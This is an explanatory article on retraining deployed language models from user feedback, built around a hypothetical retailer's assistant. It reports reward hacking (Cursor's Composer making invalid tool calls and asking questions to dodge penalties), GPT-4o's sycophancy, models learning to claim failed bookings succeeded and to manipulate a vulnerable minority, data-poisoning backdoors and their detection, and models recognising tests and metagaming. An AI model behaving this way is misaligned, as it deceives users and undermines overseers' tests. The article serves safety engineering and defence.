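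OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Neither post could provide evidence that these commitments would work.

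### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor went further and built a training loop that runs several times a day. Its model, Composer, is an agent that reads and edits code and runs commands. Most of Composer's training happens in simulated coding environments, where reward hacking already occurs. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model sometimes began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the command line. Staff watched for such habits during training and added rewards to discourage them.

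The real-time loop adds training on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version, including one drawn from its engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor deploys the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

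Cursor moves this fast so that nearly all the data come from the version of the model it is training. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on data from an older version would be more likely to keep reinforcing a behaviour after it had stopped helping. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that they need very large batches to make progress.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these changes:

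| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also seem close to what the loop rewards, so they have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test.

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in the loop. The first involved tool calls, the instructions through which Composer reads files or runs commands. Cursor discarded examples with invalid calls. Failing a task lowered the reward but making an invalid call did not, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The retailer could create the same incentive if it left every conversation that the assistant handed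 to a human agent out of the training data. The assistant might then learn to hand over anything difficult.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower the score but a clarifying question could not. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses containing an edit fell. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

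### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or calculates rewards. They also argue that hacking is harder to hide in live training than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object, so their complaints about each attempted hack serve as bug reports.

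Cursor's cases only partly support this. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but the company was discarding those examples. In the other case, staff found the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code, and the post mentions no user complaints.

The GPT-4o case is harder to reconcile with the argument, because the smaller group of users in the A/B test liked the faulty model and so helped it reach full release. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of that release from early use, including user feedback. The argument also depends, as Jackson and colleagues state, on the reward truly capturing what users want. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer records what someone enjoyed at that moment, but they may think differently after acting on the advice.

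Han and colleagues found a similar conflict when they gave the heart prediction different weights in training and tested the resulting models on Meta's users. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
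| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most aggressively trained model overused goodbyes, repeating them when a user typed gibberish. Yet this version received the most hearts, so an operator who looked only at users' reactions would have chosen it. Han and colleagues noticed the fault by reading the replies.

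The heart prediction also penalised some justified refusals, since people rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The retailer could have the same problem, because someone who is refused a stranger's address is unlikely to rate the assistant well. If ratings were the only reward, every correct refusal could train the assistant to refuse less. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two together, but they did not test this.

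*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach by another team at Meta, which built 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, whose judgements were easier to control than noisy user data. The team tried five user signals but kept only two for selecting training examples, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It concluded that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning was still an open question. Seven of the eight versions it tested after launch increased engagement, which was the product's goal but doesn't show that users were better off.

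### When users cannot see the result

Users can only object to a failure they notice. A programmer often finds out quickly when code does not run, which may be why Cursor's argument is more convincing for coding than for conversation. A customer who reads "I've issued your refund" may thank the assistant and discover days later that no money has arrived.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this difference with simulated users. Small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, attempted 30 tasks a day. Each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One type of judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. On a shopping benchmark, the simulated user knew whether the purchase was correct. On a customer-service benchmark, the user saw the conversation but not the database recording the agent's actions. The judge read these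 users' reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the user had thanked it anyway.

Politeness caused trouble even when users knew the outcome. An earlier version of the judge mistook polite remarks for approval when users had in fact given up, and three of its five training runs collapsed after one night of training on these misreadings. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcome. They then declined, and by day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of training examples, since a strict judge accepts few.

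Across 97 two-week runs on the shopping benchmark, the share of failures among the accepted attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final result, so runs that accepted a larger share of failures tended to perform worse. The models were tiny and the users simulated, so the speed of decline may not carry over to a commercial assistant. The problem of hidden outcomes should still apply, because reading customers' messages more accurately cannot reveal information the customers never had. The retailer has that information in its payment and delivery records, and could check them to confirm that a promised refund was paid before accepting the conversation as a good example.

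### Learning to manipulate a minority

A model can also learn to deceive users when they rate it without seeing the outcome of its actions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

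In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users likely to reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged them, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. If similarly susceptible customers made 2% of the retailer's requests, they would make 20,000 requests a day, but a random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two of theirs.

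The obvious remedies had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about success but learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Mixing in general safety examples had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The examples did improve its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, those tests often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original model.

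This is early evidence from small models, with other language models playing the users. Williams and colleagues also designed the vulnerable users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment does not measure how common such people are. It shows that a model can learn to treat a small group differently when that group's ratings reward it for doing so. Average scores, including those from an A/B test, could easily hide this difference.

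### Using only part of the feedback

More recent methods try to select what a model learns from a message. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into separate points and sorts them into three groups. A "Fix" is something that any correct answer to the original request needed, such as a corrected fact. A "Spec" is an optional preference, such as an analogy from cooking. "Null" covers everything that gives no reliable guidance, including unrelated new requests.

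The method trains two adapters. One learns the fixes and applies them by default. The other checks whether each new reply still lacks a relevant optional preference, so one customer's taste should not change everyone's answers. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, the average score rose from 49.2 to 55.9 for Qwen3 8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 for Ministral 3 14B. When the team trained one adapter on both fixes and preferences, the Ministral model reached only about 51, which suggests that separating them helps.

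Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks in the simulated data, compared with 50.4% in a collection of real conversations. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Experiments with simulated users may therefore make learning from feedback look easier than it is. After training on the real conversations, the Ministral model improved by only about one percentage point in a comparison of its answers to other users' questions from the same collection.

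The token-by-token method of Kleine Buening and colleagues also produced modest gains from real conversations. Training Qwen3 8B on 14,000 conversations from a collection selected for useful feedback raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%. With the same number of unselected conversations, the win rate rose to 50.7%, and the score on difficult maths and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

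In a separate test, Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model quickly followed. The same flexibility would help someone trying to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish harmless from hostile feedback. The sorting used by Li and colleagues may not solve this either, since it classifies comments by how they relate to the task. A customer's false claim that returns are free for 90 days would look like a factual correction. The main benchmarks in both papers measured answer quality, instruction-following and knowledge, not whether the models still refused forbidden requests.

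Another approach, proposed in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), is to forecast several user behaviours over different periods instead of one positive reaction. An operator can then see which behaviour a hack exploits and give that behaviour a negative weight. Meta's repeated goodbyes, for example, would presumably have raised the forecast for hearts and lowered a separate forecast for continued conversation.

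Operators could also replace customers' votes with grades from another language model, but the grading instructions can introduce the same bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined instructions that language models had written to promote values such as courtesy and support. When these instructions equated support with validating the user or avoiding disagreement, training on the grades could make a model more sycophantic. A retailer whose grading instructions reward "supportive" replies would therefore need to specify that a polite correction counts as support.

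## How is new data checked before a model is trained on it?

Suppose the retailer selects 50,000 conversations from the week's log for training. Some will contain wrong replies that pleased customers, and a few may contain a stranger's address, a garbled field or text that someone planted. A data gate must check the batch before training starts, because deleting a record later does not undo its effect on the weights.

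### The checks in order

Some faults concern a single record, which the gate can drop before continuing. Others suggest that something has gone wrong with the software or the supplier behind the whole batch, and dropping records would then only hide the problem. For the retailer, the division might look like this:

| Check | Drop the record if | Stop the run if |
|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | It lacks a field | A field is missing throughout |
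| Duplicates | It repeats another record | Copies make up an unusual share of the batch |
| Personal data and consent | The customer has not permitted this use | The detector finds almost nothing |
| Overlap with test sets | It matches a test question | Many records match |
| Harmful content | The reply breaks a rule | Such replies suddenly become common |
| Source records | Its origin is unknown | A whole delivery has no known origin |
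| Holding period | It is too recent (keep it for later) | Someone reports a fault in its source |

A schema lists the fields each record must have, such as the speaker, and the values they may take. If a software update swapped the speaker labels "customer" and "assistant", every record would still fit the schema, but the model would learn to write like a customer. Checks therefore need to cover some of the content as well as the format, for instance by confirming that the assistant's standard greeting appears under the "assistant" label.

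Duplicates matter because the model trains on every copy. If two thousand customers paste the same complaint from a social media post, that text gets two thousand times the weight of an ordinary message. Software can find exact copies quickly, and can find near-copies by comparing short runs of words.

The personal-data check replaces names, addresses and card numbers with placeholders. Customer-service logs contain many such details, so a detector that finds almost none in them has probably failed. Permission is a separate matter, since a customer who asked about a parcel has not necessarily agreed to let the retailer train on the conversation. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on the EU's code-sharing site, notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits what organisations can use personal data for and how long they can keep it.

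Overlap between the training data and a test set makes a candidate model look better than it is, because the model was trained on the answers. This overlap can happen by accident if staff run test questions on the live assistant and the log stores them as customer requests. The gate should remove the matching records from the training data and leave the test set unchanged, so that scores stay comparable from week to week.

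The check for harmful content has to judge the reply as well as the request. If a user asks for another customer's address and the assistant refuses well, the exchange is a useful training example. Dropping every forbidden request would leave the assistant with no refusals to learn from.

Source records show where each conversation came from, and the holding period gives problems time to surface. If the retailer waits two weeks, it will learn whether many of the promised refunds were paid, which accounts turned out to be fraudulent and which customers want their data deleted. Waiting also makes the training data older, so a loop like Cursor's, which depends on data from the newest model, could not wait that long.

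### Comparing the batch with earlier data

Every record may pass these checks while the batch as a whole differs from earlier ones. A common measure of the difference is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of records in each category:

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the old share of category i, q_i is its new share, and Σ sums over all categories. The index is zero when no share has changed. It equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, so swapping the two batches does not change it.

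Suppose deliveries, refunds and stock questions used to make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the retailer's conversations, and now make up 40%, 30% and 30%. Deliveries contribute 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.022, refunds contribute nothing, and stock questions contribute 0.041. The total is about 0.063. Operators usually treat a total below 0.1 as too small to worry about, so this batch would pass even though the share of stock questions has grown by half.

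The 0.1 alarm threshold is a conventional cutoff for the size of a change, not a test of whether the change is real. Chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.0001 between two batches of 50,000, so the retailer's customers have almost certainly changed what they ask about. A person should review the batch when the alarm goes off, because the shift can't be traced to any single record.

The formula also gives no finite result when a category is new, because the category's old share is zero. Park and Paul (2021), in *Continuous Adaptation for Machine Learning System to Data Changes*, suggest comparing new data with old using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each batch with the average of the two.

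Neither measure can detect a change inside a category. If refund conversations remain at 30% but their replies start promising free returns for 90 days instead of 14, the PSI is zero. Embeddings can help detect some such changes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing the embeddings of this week's refund conversations with last month's could reveal a cluster of messages unlike any earlier ones. It would probably miss the wrong return period, because two sentences that differ only in a number tend to have very similar embeddings.

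A model grader, a second language model that reads each record, could catch that error if the retailer gave it the current returns policy. It also adds cost and makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejected 1% of good conversations, the retailer would lose about 500 of them a week, perhaps mostly the unusual ones. The grader also checks only for the faults described in its instructions.

### Harm that the text does not show

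Some training examples weaken refusals without containing anything a grader would object to. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen for their effect on the model, raised attack success to more than 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

Reddy and colleagues' method compares gradients instead of words. It computes how each example would change a model's last four blocks of layers, then measures how closely this resembles the change from training on unsafe replies. They first tested it on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used to produce broad misalignment. Given one insecure and one secure example, the method scored the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time with a Qwen model. Guessing would achieve 50%.

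The team, mostly from DatologyAI, then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, and removed the worst fifth. This took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Training models on the remainder reduced the success of an automated search for jailbreaks by up to 22%, and the method did better than a model grader.

However, removing a fifth of the retailer's data could also remove useful examples. The examples that Reddy and colleagues removed included many failed tool calls, and a retailer's log will contain many order searches that returned an error. The assistant could learn from those conversations to admit that something went wrong.

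### Poisoned data and the problem with percentages

Data poisoning means deliberately adding examples to training data to change how the model behaves. The usual worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so a poisoned candidate model can pass them.

Earlier research generally assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration that included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and in the main comparison gave larger models proportionally more text. Each model's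 data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work reliably at any size with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the retailer's case. The backdoor there made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

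The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour in models of modest size, so it does not establish a universal threshold. Anthropic says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive realistic safety training, but in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

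Even so, the result is a problem for filters based on percentages. A gate that stops the run only when more than 1% of records look suspicious would let through 250 poisoned records among the retailer's 50,000 (0.5%). If all 250 concerned refunds, they would raise the PSI from zero to about 0.00006. Random inspection also becomes less effective as the dataset grows. A sample of 1,000 records would include about five of the 250 in a batch of 50,000, but would have only a 22% chance of including any in a batch of one million.

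Limits on absolute numbers make more sense. The retailer could cap how many training records may come from one account, delivery address or outside supplier, whatever the size of the batch. Someone with many accounts could evade the cap, which is one reason to keep detailed source records. Anthropic also points out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect them with methods the attacker did not foresee. A holding period gives the defender more time to do this.

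Caps would not stop every kind of poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack whose success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples in the data rather than their number. None of the 11 data-level defences they tried reliably removed the poison. They recommend combining data filters with records of where the data came from and audits of the trained model.

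### Looking for poison before and after training

One recent filter examines the shape of each record's gradient. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, reason that a poisoned example has to teach two things at once, the ordinary task and the hidden association, so its gradient should spread over more directions. They break the gradient into its 16 strongest directions and calculate how evenly it is divided among them:

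H = −(Σ s_j ln s_j) / ln 16

Here s_j is the share of direction j. H is close to 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The filter plots the scores for the whole dataset, looks for a gap between a low group and a high group, and removes the records that score above the gap.

In 16 combinations of dataset and attack, the filter caught every poisoned record, and none of the backdoors worked. It also removed a lot of clean data. Based on the published scores, more than 40% of the records it removed from the WebQA dataset were harmless. At 20 to 50 milliseconds a record, checking the retailer's batch would take 17 to 42 minutes.

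But the poisoned share in these tests was always at least 1%, twice the share that 250 records would make up in the retailer's batch. Each attack also taught the model to add the same misleading phrase to its answers. A backdoor that changed replies in more varied ways might leave a different pattern.

Checking the trained model can find problems that the data gate missed. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models to test methods for doing this. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Automated searches that optimise a prompt never recovered the trigger, finding general jailbreaks instead.

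A much simpler method tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the test was easier than real use because Hughes and colleagues had put the true trigger on the list. A real defender's list might not include it, particularly if the trigger is a phrase or a style of writing. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though a model that has become unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

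Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without a list of known ones. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and searches these for likely triggers. Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate on models of up to 14 billion weights but gives no figures in the post. It also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

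*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an independent test of the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, in which only one of 512 texts sampled from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor. The test covered a single model and did not include the rest of the scanner. The retailer is also in a stronger position than these defenders because it has its own training data and an approved reference version for comparison.

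### Training on the model's own replies

The assistant wrote half of each conversation in the retailer's log. If the retailer trains on those replies, each week's model learns from the output of the previous one.

Models trained over and over on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the real data, a danger researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2024, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises their finding. Rare material is especially vulnerable. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's conversations concerns returns from abroad, and its successor trains on 1,000 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 mentions the subject. The successor then has no example to learn from, and later models cannot recover what is missing from their data.

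*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the same thing in a simple mathematical case, where each generation estimates a bell curve from samples drawn from the previous estimate. Over successive generations, the curve narrows until it collapses to a single point.

These results depend on discarding the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares two methods, one where each round's model output replaces the earlier data and one where it is added to that data. Replacement tended towards collapse, but accumulation avoided it across several model sizes and types. In a simplified mathematical version, the error grows with every round under replacement and stays below a fixed limit under accumulation.

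Researchers still disagree about how much protection this gives. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training remains stable only if the share of real data stays high enough. But accumulation lets that share fall. If the retailer started with 10,000 replies written by staff and added 10,000 of the assistant's each week, staff replies would make up less than 2% of the data after a year. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted even with mixed data. The disagreement may partly reflect different standards, since a model can avoid complete collapse and still be worse than one trained only on real data.

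The retailer's log is only partly synthetic, because customers write their own messages and bring in new subjects, but the replies are at risk. A moving window that keeps only recent weeks, as in some of Google's pipelines, comes close to the replacement case. The retailer would do better to keep a permanent set of replies written by staff, add to it regularly, and label every reply in the log as written by a person, by the model, or by the model and corrected by a person.

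### Tracing a bad batch and deleting a customer's data

Suppose staff discover that an outside supplier's conversations from three weeks ago contain false refund rules. They need to know which records came from that supplier, which datasets included them, which adapters trained on those datasets, and when each adapter served customers. This history is the data's lineage.

Google Cloud recommends storing, for every run, the versions of the pipeline and its components, the settings, who or what started it, the location of the prepared data and a pointer to the previous model. This information is enough to trace a batch, but to find a single customer's conversations in a cleaned dataset, the retailer also needs an identifier for each record that remains after names are removed and is stored separately under tighter access.

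Storing each collection of data separately can make it easier to remove. In the image-recognition project that Park and Paul describe, each new collection goes into its own numbered folder, so a training run can use the first and third and leave out the second. The retailer could give each week and each supplier a separate folder.

A deletion request applies to more than the data in the training folder. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* lists validation sets, input logs, user feedback and backup copies as places where personal data may remain, and advises recording what the organisation deleted, when, and on whose authority. For the retailer, the list would also include the examples it keeps for replay and any stored embeddings.

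Even a complete deletion leaves the trained weights as they were. The reason lies in how training proceeds:

θ_(k+1) = θ_k − η g_k(θ_k)

g_k is the gradient at step k, and η is the learning rate. A record used at step k changes the weights, so training computes every later gradient from those changed weights. Subtracting the step afterwards would not undo its effect on later steps. The model may also have memorised the record and be able to repeat it.

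The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the data. *‘Disgorgement’: Amazon researchers suggest ways to get rid of bad AI data* (Quach, 2024) describes attempts to reduce the retraining needed. One method divides the training data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. Deleting data from one shard then requires retraining only that shard's model. However, each model has less data to learn from, which can reduce quality. Amazon had not applied these methods to a commercial model at the time. Other researchers are working on machine unlearning, which tries to suppress the influence of particular records without retraining from scratch.

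The retailer has a simpler option because it trains a new adapter every week. If it trains each one from the same base model, a deleted record stops influencing the assistant as soon as the next adapter replaces the current one. If it continues from last week's adapter, the record keeps influencing every later adapter. To remove that influence, the retailer must go back to the last adapter trained before the record arrived and repeat the later rounds without it. Neither approach removes data from the supplier's base weights. For that data, the retailer can only ask the supplier to act and use an output filter to block the information in the meantime.

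## What should a retrained model pass before it replaces the current one?

By Monday morning the retailer has a candidate adapter, trained on data that passed its checks. The data checks could not show how training would change the assistant, so the retailer now has to test the adapter. It should write down the passing scores before testing, because staff who have waited all weekend for a new version can easily find reasons to accept a disappointing result.

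### What the gate covers

A candidate that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, and one that grants every request looks extremely helpful. The gate therefore has to test for opposite faults at once. The retailer's might look like this:

| Test | What the retailer counts | If the candidate does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Task quality | Wrong answers about orders, returns and stock | Block beyond a set margin |
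| Safety | Forbidden requests that it fulfils | Block beyond a set margin |
| Over-refusal | Legitimate requests that it refuses | Block beyond a set margin |
| Flattery | Customers' false claims that it accepts | Block beyond a set margin |
| Deception | Actions that it reports but did not take | Block beyond a set margin |
| Groups and languages | All of the above, counted separately | Block for a large loss, ask a person to review a small one |
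| Style | Length and tone of replies | Record only |

The flattery test checks, for instance, whether the assistant agrees when a customer wrongly insists that returns are free for 90 days. OpenAI had no such test when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. To test for deception, staff can make the refund software return an error and count how often the candidate model tells the customer that the money is on its way. The grader needs to see the software's record as well as the reply.

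A serious loss in one group can barely change the average. If 4% of customers write in Polish and the failure rate in Polish rises from 1% to 6%, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. Scoring Polish separately would help, but a test set of 5,000 prompts with the same mix of languages contains only 200 in Polish, and the current version would fail about two of them. The retailer has to write extra Polish prompts or accept that it can detect only large losses in Polish.

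### How much worse is too much?

Suppose the current version breaks policy on 1% of forbidden test requests. With a small test set, an ordinary significance test will rarely show that the candidate is worse, even if it is. If the current version fails two prompts out of 200 and the candidate fails four, the difference could easily be chance, but the true failure rate may also have doubled.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The candidate passes only if the results show that it is no worse than the current version by more than a set margin:

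(r_new − r_old) + 1.645 · SE < δ

Here r_new and r_old are the failure rates in the test, δ is the margin, and SE is the standard error, the typical size of a difference caused by chance. The factor 1.645 sets the one-sided error at 5%, so a candidate that is worse by exactly δ has a 5% chance of passing.

The retailer can work out in advance how many prompts it needs for each version:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / δ²

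The p terms are the true failure rates. The factor 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so a candidate exactly as safe as the current version has an 80% chance of passing. With both rates at 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 4,900. If the current version fails 49 of its 4,900 prompts, the candidate passes with at most 56 failures. The half-point margin equals about 24 extra failures, but the gate allows only seven because the candidate's low failure count may be partly luck.

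The margin can't be derived from statistics, so the retailer has to choose it by deciding how many additional failures it will tolerate. A margin of half a percentage point would allow about five more forbidden requests to succeed each day, out of 1,000 attempts. For over-refusal, the same margin would allow nearly 5,000 more refused customers a day. Suppose the retailer will tolerate only 1,000 more, a margin of 0.1 points, and the current version refuses 0.5% of legitimate requests. The retailer would then need to test each version on about 61,500 prompts, because halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

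These figures assume that each version gets its own independent prompts. Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number, because some prompts are hard for any version and their difficulty then cancels out. Only the prompts on which exactly one version fails affect the comparison:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / δ²

Here d is the share of such prompts. If the two versions fail independently, d is 1.98% and n is still 4,900. If half of each version's failures fall on the same prompts, d drops to 1% and about 2,500 prompts are enough. Running each prompt several times also helps because replies vary, but it does not make the test cover more situations.

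For the worst failures, such as giving out a stranger's address, the retailer may require a perfect score. But a model that fails once in a thousand attempts still has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without a failure, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. A perfect score on 3,000 prompts therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That bound is tolerable if all the prompts are attempts to obtain an address, but if they are a random sample of all requests, it would allow 1,000 bad replies a day. Shorter tests are easier to pass without a failure, so staff must fix the number of prompts beforehand.

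### Fifty-two gates a year

Comparing each candidate with both its predecessor and the fixed reference version keeps weekly losses of half a point from adding up to 26 points in a year. Suppose policy violations rise by 0.1 points a week, well within the weekly margin. With 4,900 prompts and a one-point margin against the reference version, the gate would probably start blocking candidates around the seventh week.

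The retailer will eventually want a new reference version, for example when it moves to another base model. Changing the reference resets the allowance, so a person should approve the change after comparing the new reference with all earlier ones. Replacing the reference automatically every few weeks would bring back the original problem more slowly.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad candidate will pass. If the retailer changes a setting and retrains after each failure, ten candidates that are each half a point worse than the current model have a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A loop like Cursor's, with a new version every five hours, produces about 1,750 candidates a year. If a tenth of them were half a point worse, about nine would pass.

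The gate can also block good candidates. With five blocking tests at 80% power, a candidate that matches the current version on every test would pass all five only about a third of the time, assuming the results are independent. Raising the power of each test to 98% would let nine in ten through, but the safety test alone would need about 10,800 prompts per version. A retailer that skips this calculation may block most releases for no good reason, and staff will soon learn to override the gate.

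A test set also becomes less useful as staff reuse it. They look at the prompts that a candidate failed, add similar training examples and test again. Scores on those prompts then rise faster than performance with customers, even if no test prompt enters the training data. The retailer can keep a stable core of prompts to follow the trend and replace the rest regularly. It can also keep a separate set that staff use a few times a year and never read. If scores improve on old prompts but not on new ones, the old set has lost much of its value.

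### Errors in the grading

Staff cannot read tens of thousands of replies every week, so a language model will grade most of them. Suppose the grader catches 90% of policy violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies. If the true violation rate is 1%, the measured rate will be 1.89%, and more than half of the flagged replies will be acceptable. The false alarms add noise, and the missed violations shrink the measured difference between versions. The retailer would need about 11,600 prompts per version to detect the same difference that it could detect with 4,900 if the grader made no errors.

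Testing more prompts cannot correct the comparison if the grader's error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose the candidate breaks policy 1.5% of the time, but in a polite, roundabout style, and the grader catches only half of these violations. The measured rate will be about 1.74%, so the candidate will appear safer than the current version. People have to grade a sample of replies from both versions, including replies that the grader passed, to find this fault. The retailer should also use the same grader, with the same instructions, for every version it compares.

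### Tests that the model recognises

A test result is useful only if the model would behave the same way with a customer. OpenAI says that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured at OpenAI how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each one. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to base most of its judgements on obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

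A model can recognise a test when asked without having thought about it during the task, so the team also looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about the oversight process. This appeared in 76% of tests for reward hacking and 62% of tests for scheming, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. A model has little reason to solve maths problems differently when someone is checking, and on AIME, a mathematics competition, metagaming appeared in just 1.5% of transcripts even though the model identified nearly all of them as tests.

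A model may behave worse when it suspects a test. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use, possibly because of what they thought the tests were for. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

This is a reason to compare versions rather than trust any absolute failure rate. But the comparison is fair only if both versions respond to the artificial setting in the same way, and retraining can change how a model responds, so the retailer should also measure test recognition in each candidate. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training its largest models go further and recommend thresholds that block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

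### Replaying real conversations

Operators can avoid many of the clues that a model is being tested by building tests from real traffic. Williams and colleagues do this with a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The candidate model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and model graders count the known kinds. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations to check whether the simulation predicted its behaviour correctly.

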